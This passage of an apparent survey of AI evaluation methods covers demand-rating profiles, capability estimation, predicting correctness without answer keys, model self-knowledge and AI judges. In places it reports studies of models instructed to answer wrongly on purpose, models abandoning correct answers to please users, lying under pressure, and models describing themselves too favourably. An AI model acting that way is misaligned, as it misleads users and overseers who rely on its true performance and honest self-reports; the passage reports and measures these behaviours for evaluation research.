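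To check these ratings, five members of the team that developed the method rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 normally counts as good, and was lowest for applied science, at 0.75. Outsiders who had only the rubrics might agree less.

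### ADeLe: profiling a system and predicting its results

The team then ran 15 language models on the items. To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they kept only items on which no other demand exceeded the demand for natural science. They calculated the model's success rate at each level, fitted a falling curve to those rates, and took the level at which the curve crossed 50% as the model's ability. For Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, 3,785 items remained after filtering, and the ability was 4.3.

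The model's average score on those items was 62%. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 item would lower the average to below 40%, but it wouldn't change the success rate at each level or the ability estimate of 4.3. Results from other systems don't affect that estimate either, whereas IRT estimates can shift whenever new systems are added to the data. Ability estimates above 5 are less reliable because there are few items at the top of the scale, and the fit includes an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, that carries half the total weight.

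Repeating this for every scale gives the model's profile. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 items tested this.

The ratings also help explain what a benchmark measures. One benchmark of civil service exam questions, designed to test logical reasoning, also demands considerable competence in most of the other abilities. When the work appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026, Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) attributed the dispute over whether AI can reason partly to differences between tests, some of which demand only basic reasoning while others demand far more.

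An evaluator could predict success by comparing the profile with a task's ratings, but the team got better results from a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no conditions on the 19 numbers, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning exceeds 3. The researchers trained a separate forest on each model's passes and failures, which took about four seconds. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model that, for each target model, took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meanings of words.

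The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Each figure is an average over the 15 models from the March 2025 preprint, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

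On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model did. Their advantage appeared on new benchmarks, where word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. A likely reason is that wording associated with failure on one benchmark means something different on another, while a high demand for logic makes most questions harder. The ratings' calibration held up better than their discrimination, with calibration error rising only from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks. A user could therefore trust the predicted number of successes in a large batch more than a prediction of which items will fail.

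The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models. o1 already passed 84% of the items, and today's leading models are far more capable, so the same items would produce even fewer failures to learn from. They propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+, but this would also require harder items.

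A forest that used only the six most informative scales predicted about as well as one that used the full set, so the full set is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. The test can also be smaller. Leaving out most of the items with similar demands gave nearly the same profiles, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 scales to select small sets of test items and save computing time.

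### Measurement layouts: when a task demands several abilities

The random forest learns from data how demands combine, but it doesn't express the result as a simple rule. Measurement layouts, a method from Burden and colleagues, make the rule explicit. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, apply the method to current systems. For each ability that a task requires, they calculate a margin:

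margin = capability − demand

They then combine the margins into a single number, M, and convert it into a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + M)))

The intercept α raises or lowers all the probabilities together, and is zero in the example below. Abilities with a demand of zero don't affect the probability.

Suppose a system has a capability of 3.5 in reasoning and 4.2 in knowledge, and a task demands 4 and 2. The margins are −0.5 and +2.2. If the weakest margin decides, M is −0.5 and the chance of success is about 38%. If the margins average, M is 0.85 and the chance is about 70%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise called a soft minimum, in which the weaker margins count for more:

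M = −(1/τ) ln(average of exp(−τ × margin))

The setting τ (tau) controls how much more they count. As τ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as τ grows, it approaches the weakest margin. With τ = 1, the chance of success in the example is 53%. The rules differ even more if the system's knowledge rises to 10 while its reasoning stays the same:

| Rule | Chance with knowledge 4.2 | Chance with knowledge 10 |
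|---|---|---|
| Weakest margin decides | 38% | 38% |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 53% | 55% |
| Margins average | 70% | 98% |

Averaging makes sense if great knowledge can replace reasoning, for example when the system remembers the solution to a similar problem. Otherwise, 98% is far too high.

An evaluator estimates the capabilities by working backwards from the system's results with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how likely it made the result. Suppose a system's reasoning capability is either 3 or 5, with equal probability, and the system passes an item that demands only reasoning, at level 4. The chance of a pass was 27% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so the probability that the capability is 5 rises from 50% to 73%. A second pass on a similar item raises it to 88%. The full method estimates all the capabilities at once, over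 a continuous range of values. When few items test an ability, the range of plausible values stays wide, a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

Prunty and colleagues used simulations to choose τ = 1. They created 20 artificial systems with known capabilities. For each value of τ they tested, they generated passes and failures, then tried to recover the capabilities from these results using the same τ. With averaging, the correlation between true and recovered capabilities was 0.79 on average and 0.61 for the worst-recovered ability. With τ = 1, these figures were 0.84 and 0.76. With τ = 2, the average was slightly higher, but the figure for the worst-recovered ability fell to 0.72.

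These results show which rule makes capabilities easiest to recover, not which one real AI systems follow, because the same rule generated and analysed the data. Prunty and colleagues leave the question of which rule real systems follow to future work. An evaluator could help to answer it by measuring a system's capabilities on tasks with a single demand, for which all three rules make the same prediction, and then giving it tasks that combine demands. On 100 tasks like the one in the example, averaging predicts about 70 successes and the weakest-margin rule about 38, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Single-demand tasks are hard to find, however, and the ADeLe team found very few items in existing benchmarks that demand only one ability.

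### Applying profiles to work

Prunty and colleagues began with their own list of 18 capabilities, chosen for their relevance to everyday work, and 19,535 benchmark items. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash independently rated the demands of each item. Some of the systems the researchers later profiled came from the same families as these two models, but they argue that applying a rubric written by experts differs from answering the questions. They dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings did not agree reliably. The demands for many of the remaining 16 rose and fell together, which made their effects hard to separate, so the researchers merged them into eight.

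Six models from Google and OpenAI had similar strengths and weaknesses. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, cause-and-effect reasoning and keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, stood out most in planning. The high scores are partly extrapolated. The average estimate for factual knowledge was about 5.6, but no test item required level 5 of any capability and few required level 4.

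The overall height of a profile is also harder to establish than its shape, because the predictions don't change if every capability goes up by one and the intercept goes down by one. In the simulations, fitting a separate intercept for each system recovered the shape well, with a correlation of 0.92, but hardly recovered the height, with a correlation of 0.12. Fitting a single intercept for all the systems raised the correlation for height to 0.98. However, the simulated systems did share an intercept, which may not be true of real systems.

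Workplace tasks rarely come as written items that a model can rate, so Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees and kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and distributed 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points.

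This measures how important each capability is to an activity, not how high a level of it the activity demands. If an activity is 60% reasoning and 40% knowledge, the system in the earlier example scores 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 3.78, whether the job is checking invoices or proving theorems. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as comparisons between systems, useful for deciding what to try first, and not as probabilities of success.

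Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Employees gave similar weights to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, so the ranking barely changed between activities. For most purposes, a buyer would have learned about as much from a general ranking. Socially oriented activities such as building rapport were a partial exception, because the small GPT-4o mini moved ahead of the other mid-ranked systems there.

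Prunty and colleagues also point out that employees describe what a task requires of a person. Human programmers rely on planning and practised procedures, but an AI system may get the same result by recognising familiar patterns. Tools and external memory can also make up for a model's weaknesses, but the profiles cover the models alone. Measuring how much these differences matter would require results from real use.

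### Predicting from model size and benchmark scores

An evaluator who has total scores but no item-level results can look for patterns across benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined this idea with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Ordinary scaling laws require a developer to train similar models at several sizes, but Ruan and colleagues used 77 existing models from 21 families.

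Ruan and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated scores as a few weighted sums. Three of these sums explained about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The researchers interpreted the three as general, reasoning and programming capability. Within a family of models, each rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation, though some families got more capability from the same computation than others.

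Ruan and colleagues then used these capabilities to predict other results:

ln(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + w

Here E is the model's error rate on the new task, S is its set of capability values, and β and w are numbers fitted to models that have already been tested on the task. The method used weaker models' agent results and ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The prediction didn't depend on how much computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, because S came from GPT-4's own scores on simple benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues also found that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth curve, which they could fit using small models.

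Kearns found that the main component, like the dominant trait in standard factor models, largely reflects model size. Principal component analysis also treats measurement error as capability. For example, if a model scores high because it saw some of the questions in training, part of that advantage is counted as capability. The factor models psychologists use allow for measurement error, but they don't account for model size.

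Kearns's structured capabilities model, published in February 2026, combines the two approaches. It uses an AI system's size to help predict its capability, and its capability to predict its benchmark scores. It allows for error at both steps, since systems of the same size can differ in capability and equally capable systems can get different scores. The model outperformed observational scaling laws, the established method, on unfamiliar benchmarks. It also fitted the leaderboard data better than standard factor models on measures that penalise complexity. However, evaluators need to know each system's size, which developers often keep secret for their leading systems.

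### Forecasting from a description alone

All these methods need results from the target model on some tests. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to predict benchmark scores from a written description alone. They collected 2,290 scores that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved in published experiments. For each score, they prepared a description of the task, the data, the scoring and the prompts that left out the benchmark's name and any results. A second language model then predicted the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

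The best forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-5, was off by an average of 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 points on results from 2025. Predicting the average score every time would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. The 2025 results came out after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model can't have remembered them. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average.

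An error of nearly 15 points is too large for most decisions about delegation, since the true score could easily be 55% or 85% when the forecast is 70%. Relative difficulty was easier to predict. Park and colleagues paired subsets of the same benchmark, keeping the model, prompts and scoring the same within each pair. GPT-5 identified the harder subset much more often than chance, especially when the true scores were far apart. A researcher could use such forecasts to decide which new tests are worth building, but would still have to run the tests to learn the scores.

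### Why one system's failures are harder to predict

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the peculiarities of the system attempting it by comparing performance on mathematics problems in 15 languages. The study adapted 100 templates for school-level word problems from GSM-Symbolic, an existing English benchmark. Native speakers translated the templates with the help of AI, and a program varied the names and numbers to generate 20 versions of each template per language, or 30,000 problems in total. Because the mathematics is the same in every language, differences in a model's score between languages must come from the language and how the model handles it.

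Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts how well an AI model performs in a language from the AI model's size, whether it reasoned at length, the amount of text available on the web in that language, and the language's grammatical distance from English. According to the fit, a model with 32 billion parameters performs in Marathi about as well as one with 10 billion performs in English. They then left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other 14.

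Language features predicted a language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points, but the error in predicting a particular model's score in that language was about 6 points. These errors were 63% and 39% smaller, respectively, than those from using averages. The features explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models performed in particular languages. Chance played only a small part in the weaker predictions for individual models, since a model's measured score in one language had a standard error of about 2.3 points.

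Some of the misses were very large. The fit predicted from model size and the features of English that Apertus-70B, an open model, would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. On average, Apertus models scored about 21 points lower in English than in other languages, whereas models usually do better in English. Several large models also did far worse in Estonian than predicted. These errors largely cancel out when a language's scores are averaged over about 50 model configurations, but they matter a great deal to someone who has to use one of those models.

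The same features, the amount of text available in a language and its distance from English, didn't predict how much accuracy fell when problems were given new names and numbers. These changes lowered accuracy by about 3 points, with drops ranging from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian.

The difficulty of a task is easier to predict than the peculiar failures of one system. The same tasks are hard for many systems for the same reasons, which the tasks' features can capture. A peculiar failure may come from a gap in one developer's training data, which neither a description of the task nor the results of other systems would reveal. The best way to predict such failures is to give the system a short trial on the new task. When Enevoldsen and colleagues added results from ten templates in the new language, the error for a particular model fell from 5.98 to 4.19 points.

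## Predicting whether an answer is right without an answer key

A short trial on a new task works only if someone can mark the answers, which is often expensive. A company that uses a language model to summarise 10,000 contracts, for example, does so to avoid having people read them all. Without an answer key, an evaluator needs another way to predict whether an answer is right. The evaluator could use signs of uncertainty from the target model itself, or a second system that has learned where the target model tends to fail. Which source is better depends largely on whether the target model has information about its own answers that an outsider can't get.

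### Follow-up questions

The obvious approach is to ask the target model whether its answer is correct. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) put about 50 yes-or-no questions to the model after it has answered, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" They wrote a few themselves and had GPT-4 generate another 40. They send each question separately, along with the original question and answer, so that one reply can't influence another.

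For each reply, the researchers record the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no". They also record the model's confidence before and after seeing its own answer and, for questions with fixed options, the probability of each option. A linear predictor multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers need a set of marked answers to find the weights, but the predictor can then assess new answers without a key.

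The replies can be useful even when they are false. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after its right answers and 0.90 after its wrong ones. The model seems confident in both cases, but the predictor can learn that 0.90 suggests a wrong answer. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences still produced useful probabilities, though real questions generally worked better.

The table shows the AUROC for some of the models and datasets that Sam and colleagues tested. The predictor in the last column needs more than black-box access because it uses the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model produces its next word.

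| Target model and task | One confidence question | Follow-up questions | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama3-70B, hate speech (DHate) | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-70B, common sense (WinoGrande) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.68 | 0.68 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.55 | 0.73 | – |

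On factual questions, the model's replies to follow-up questions predicted correctness better than its hidden state did, which is surprising because the model's internal states produce those replies. A likely reason is that a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a predictor can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, whereas the follow-up questions provide only about 50. The hidden-state predictor also read just one position in the text, while the follow-up questions made the model process its answer again. On hate speech, the hidden state separated right from wrong answers perfectly and the follow-up questions did not.

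Results were weaker for OpenAI's models. On factual questions, GPT-4o-mini's responses to 50 follow-ups predicted whether its answer was right no better than its response to one confidence question did. Sampling ten answers and measuring how often they agreed worked slightly better, at 0.70. On mathematics and programming problems, however, the follow-up method clearly beat the other black-box methods for this model. A predictor also kept much of its accuracy when applied to another dataset or model. One trained on Llama3-8B scored 0.83 on the much larger Llama3-70B.

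The method works best when the provider returns output probabilities. If it doesn't, an evaluator can ask each follow-up question several times and count how often the model replies "yes". In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. But asking 50 questions ten times each would require 500 extra replies per answer. Fewer questions may be enough. On one dataset, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90 for Llama3-8B, compared with 0.95 for the full set.

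Sam and colleagues also used the replies to detect tampering. They gave some copies of GPT-4o-mini hidden instructions to answer questions wrongly, and a predictor distinguished these from normal copies 93% of the time. Another predictor distinguished GPT-4o-mini's replies from those of three other models almost perfectly. A customer could use such a predictor to check whether a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

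### Correctness models

The follow-up method needs the target model's cooperation for every answer. A correctness model relies instead on the target's record of past successes and failures, which a judge model normally doesn't have. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used correctness models to test whether a language model is better than other models at predicting its own correctness.

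Each target model answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark in its own words, and a judge model with the answer key marked the responses. A second language model was then fine-tuned on about 10,000 of these records. This model receives the question, the target's name and the response, and is trained to output "yes" if the response is right and "no" if it is wrong. The probability it gives to "yes" is its estimate of P(correct | question, response). The test used about 3,500 other questions.

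A strong predictor can judge a response well by solving the question itself and comparing answers. The researchers therefore trained another version that never sees the response and estimates P(correct | question), the chance that the target will get the question right. This version can also save money, because a user can send a question elsewhere before the target has attempted it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) requires predictors to work without the target's outputs, partly so that the target can't manipulate them.

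With the response hidden, Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2%. These percentages are less impressive than they look. Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always said "yes" would have done about as well. The AUROC is more informative because that predictor would score only 0.5:

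| Target | Predictor | Response hidden | Response visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Each model predicts both targets, so averaging over the pair cancels out differences in general predictive skill. With responses hidden, self-prediction averages 0.755 and prediction by the other model 0.743. An advantage this small is weak evidence of self-knowledge. With responses visible, self-prediction averages 0.813 and prediction by the other model 0.830, so the advantage disappears.

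Qwen was better at spotting Llama's errors than its own, probably because a model that gets a question wrong will often make the same mistake when it checks the answer. Qwen answers more questions correctly than Llama, scoring 83.5% on MMLU, so it can recognise many of Llama's mistakes. When a model's work needs checking, the checker's ability seems to matter more than whether it is checking its own answers. Xiao and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for models judging their own answers in other model families, or without fine-tuning.

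If a model's self-knowledge adds little to predictions of whether its answers are right, one predictor can serve many target models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight target models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They also trained eight separate predictors, each on one target's records, with the same total amount of data and training. The shared predictor did better on all eight targets, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC.

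The shared predictor also did far better than Llama3-70B, a much larger model, did at judging its own answers without training. On those answers, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85 and a calibration error of 0.03, while the probability that Llama assigned to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.58 and a calibration error of 0.20. The predictor also worked for models missing from its training data. On the small Phi-3-mini, it scored 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

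To find out where this skill comes from, the researchers removed information step by step. Accuracy fell when they replaced the full response with only the chosen letter, so the wording of an answer contains useful clues. It fell again when they removed the letter, since the predictor could no longer check the choice against its own knowledge. Removing the target's name from the version given only the letter lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, which was still above the 74.5% of a predictor trained on one target. Much of what the shared predictor learns therefore applies to language models in general.

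The predictor trained on MMLU transferred less well to a different kind of question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was 0.105 against 0.023. Adjusting its probabilities with only 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 marked answers, reduced the calibration error to 0.031. ADeLe's demand ratings had the opposite problem on new benchmarks, where their predictions were well calibrated but ranked answers less well.

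An evaluator who can't train a model can put past results in the prompt. Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar questions from the target model's record, along with its answers and marks. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B's predictions about Gemma3-27B from 80.7% to 83.3%, but didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Whether a model can describe its own behaviour

Knowing whether one answer is right is a narrow form of self-knowledge. A developer might also want to ask a model how often it would fail or misbehave in situations that are expensive to test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined such predictions for twelve model entries from six laboratories. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

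One of the nine evaluations measured capability, and the others measured behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. Blandfort and Pawar divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate in each condition. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A predictor estimates the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B estimated that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so a developer couldn't use its estimates to find where the risk is greatest.

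The table gives the average correlations over all models and evaluations with usable data.

| Information given | Who predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The same measured rates | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
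| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average | 0.53 |

Comparing a model with the outside analyst is the fairest test of self-knowledge because both had the same record. If the model could add private information to that record, it should have predicted better than the analyst. Instead the analyst did better, although the margin is uncertain (the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.19). The same analyst was used throughout, and it may simply be better at reading records than some of the smaller models. But asking a model about AI agents in general also worked at least as well as asking it about itself, and the predictor's skill was the same in both cases.

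On the capability evaluation, other models' average results correlated with a target model's results at 0.83. The target's own predictions correlated at only 0.43, even when it saw the exact questions. So other models' results are a better guide to which subjects a new model will do badly on than its own predictions are. An evaluator would still need some results from the new model to know whether it is stronger or weaker overall.

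This result also says little about whether models know their own abilities. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is particular to it with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation with other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, the share is about 0.05. The estimate for capability was about 0.04, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. For some tests of whether an agent follows company policy, the share was as high as 0.97. A model's failure to predict itself is more informative on those tests, though they involve long interactions and the models saw only the opening situation.

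Models also described themselves too favourably. Given only a description of the situation, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower on average for themselves than for AI agents in general on the evaluations where a high rate is harmful. On capability, where a high rate is good, naming the model as the subject raised the predictions. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

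Training a model on its own record only partly solves the problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way, and the models improved at predicting the kinds of behaviour in their training data. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### Telling self-knowledge from similarity

Some studies find an advantage for self-prediction. The best-known is by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that this model was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the underlying criterion as a predictive advantage over an equally informed outsider.

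*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied the same idea to explanations. A predictor tried to forecast a model's behaviour using an explanation of one of the model's answers. The explanation came either from the model itself or from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested. This included the Gemma 3 models, which aren't reasoning models, though access to their own reasoning might account for the advantage in models that are.

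However, if most language models would answer a question the same way, a model can predict its own answer correctly without introspection, by describing what language models usually do. Comparing its predictions with other models' behaviour as well as its own can detect this. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' predictions from the exact test questions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so nearly all of their accuracy came from similarity between models.

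The same problem can hide real self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 out of 100 questions. An outsider who always predicts that A will get the same result as B will be correct on those 80 without knowing anything about A, and wrong on the other 20. Any private information A has should make a difference on those 20 questions.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors of whether a target model would answer a question correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each predictor used the hidden state of either the target or, as a control, another model as it read the question. On the full test sets, the target's own hidden state gave little or no advantage. When the same predictors were tested only on questions where the two models' results differed, it gave an advantage of about 5% on factual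 questions. This advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but not in mathematics.

This difference between subjects makes sense. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on its training, which another model can't observe, whereas anyone can see how hard a mathematics problem is by reading it. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. The outside predictor may have learned to use signs that its own model will succeed, and on the selected questions those signs are always misleading. The control therefore gives good evidence that private information exists, but may exaggerate how much it helps.

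In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also predicted whether a model would be right from its hidden state before it answered, and found a similar division between facts and mathematics. Their predictor beat black-box methods and the model's own stated confidence on several sets of factual questions, but was unreliable on mathematics. Both studies used internal states, so they don't show that a model can report this information when asked.

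Other experiments suggest that models often can't judge their own states better than an outsider could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues had models write a sentence and then guess their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The models nearly always guessed "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did. Song and colleagues compare such guesses to a patient reading a thermometer. The answer may be right, but anyone else could have read it too. They argue that real introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

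By that standard, a fair comparison should include simple predictors outside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested a linear predictor that had only the numerical representation of the prompt's words from before the model processed them. In the experiments the paper examined, this predictor did as well as the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested self-prediction on errors that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on data about itself and, in a separate run, on the same kind of data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as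 well as the other predicted its own.

Models may still have some access to their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a running model. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had affected any text they could have read for clues. But noticing an artificial disturbance is a different skill from knowing which tasks one will fail. At present, an outsider with a good record of a model's past results can usually estimate its capabilities at least as reliably as the model itself can.

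### Estimating accuracy on a whole dataset

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how many answers are right, not which ones. The average of a correctness model's probabilities estimates the target's accuracy. The error of that estimate can't exceed the calibration error, because overestimates and underestimates in different groups of predictions both add to the calibration error but can cancel out in the average. Xiao and colleagues' predictor would therefore have misjudged accuracy on TriviaQA by at most 10.5 percentage points before its probabilities were adjusted and by at most 3.1 afterwards.

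*On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve ways of estimating a model's accuracy from unmarked data. Its main experiments used one model, Llama3-8B, on ten datasets. The simplest method that uses the model's output averages its confidence across the answers. Another sets a confidence threshold using marked answers. If 70 out of 100 marked answers are right, the evaluator chooses a threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 70 of the 100. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on 60% of the answers in a new, unmarked set, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The more elaborate methods measure the model's uncertainty on many marked sets, for example by how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers, and fit a line relating uncertainty to accuracy.

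| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 28.7 |
| Threshold set on marked answers | 4.4 |
| Accuracy on earlier marked data, reused unchanged | 3.5 |
| Line fitted to uncertainty | 3.4 |

Average confidence failed because the model was badly overconfident. The best single methods did only slightly better than ignoring the new answers and assuming that accuracy would stay the same. This was a good assumption because the marked and unmarked questions came from the same dataset.

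The methods are more useful if they still work when the questions change, but the results varied widely. When the questions changed from film reviews to product reviews, the best method was off by 3.6 points. When they changed from a test of everyday reasoning to one of errors in summaries, the best method was off by about 25 points. A user would probably do worse, because Hu and colleagues could identify the best method for each pair of datasets only after seeing the true accuracy.

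Predicting where a model will do worse may be easier than predicting its exact accuracy. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the errors of four text classifiers, then ranked 15 domains by predicted accuracy. The rankings were more reliable when the true differences between domains were large and when the predicted errors matched the classifiers' actual patterns of failure. An evaluator could use the ranking to decide which domains to check by hand first.

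Checking a small random sample of answers by hand can give a useful estimate of a model's accuracy. If the model is right 65% of the time, marking about 125 answers gives an average error of 3.4 points, the same as the best single methods in the table. Marking ten gives an average error of about 12 points, half that of the best method in the hardest change of dataset. Because the sample comes from the new questions, the estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on how closely they resemble old ones.

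## Using an AI as examiner

Marking even a small sample by hand takes an expert's time, so evaluators often give the job to another language model. A judge model can mark single answers as right or wrong. More ambitiously, it can try to judge how capable a system is by reading its work. When two pupils both reach the right answer, a good teacher can often tell how capable each one is by looking at how they got there. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* recreated the problem of two systems with perfect scores and tested whether AI judges can do the same.

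### Correct answers to easy questions

The researchers grouped language models by the half-year in which they were released. The models from one period served as targets, and seven or eight models from the period before served as references. The main results cover 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They included weaker models in each period so that a method couldn't do well by rating every new model highly.

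The easy items were those that the three strongest reference models had all solved. The researchers sampled up to 100 of these per domain, spread over the range of difficulty, and kept only the correct transcripts. They used item response theory to measure each target's true ability on the harder items.

They compared four ways of getting information out of the transcripts:

- Surface features: a program records 13 simple properties, such as length, the number of tool calls and how often the model hedges or corrects itself.
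- Embeddings: another program turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.
- Single ratings: a judge model reads one transcript and rates the system's capability from 1 to 10, where 3 is an average person and 6 is on a par with the top 1% of people.
- Pairs: a judge model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and says which one came from the more capable system.

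Each method used the reference models to convert its output into an ability estimate. The baseline was simply the reference models' average ability.

### From verdicts to an ability estimate

A verdict on a pair shows only which system the judge prefers. To find out how large a difference in ability the verdicts imply, the researchers first had the judge compare the reference models with one another. From these comparisons they calculated the judge's sensitivity, k, which is how steeply its preference for the stronger model rises with the gap in ability. Each reference model then gives an estimate for the target:

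target's ability = reference's ability + (log-odds that the target wins) / k

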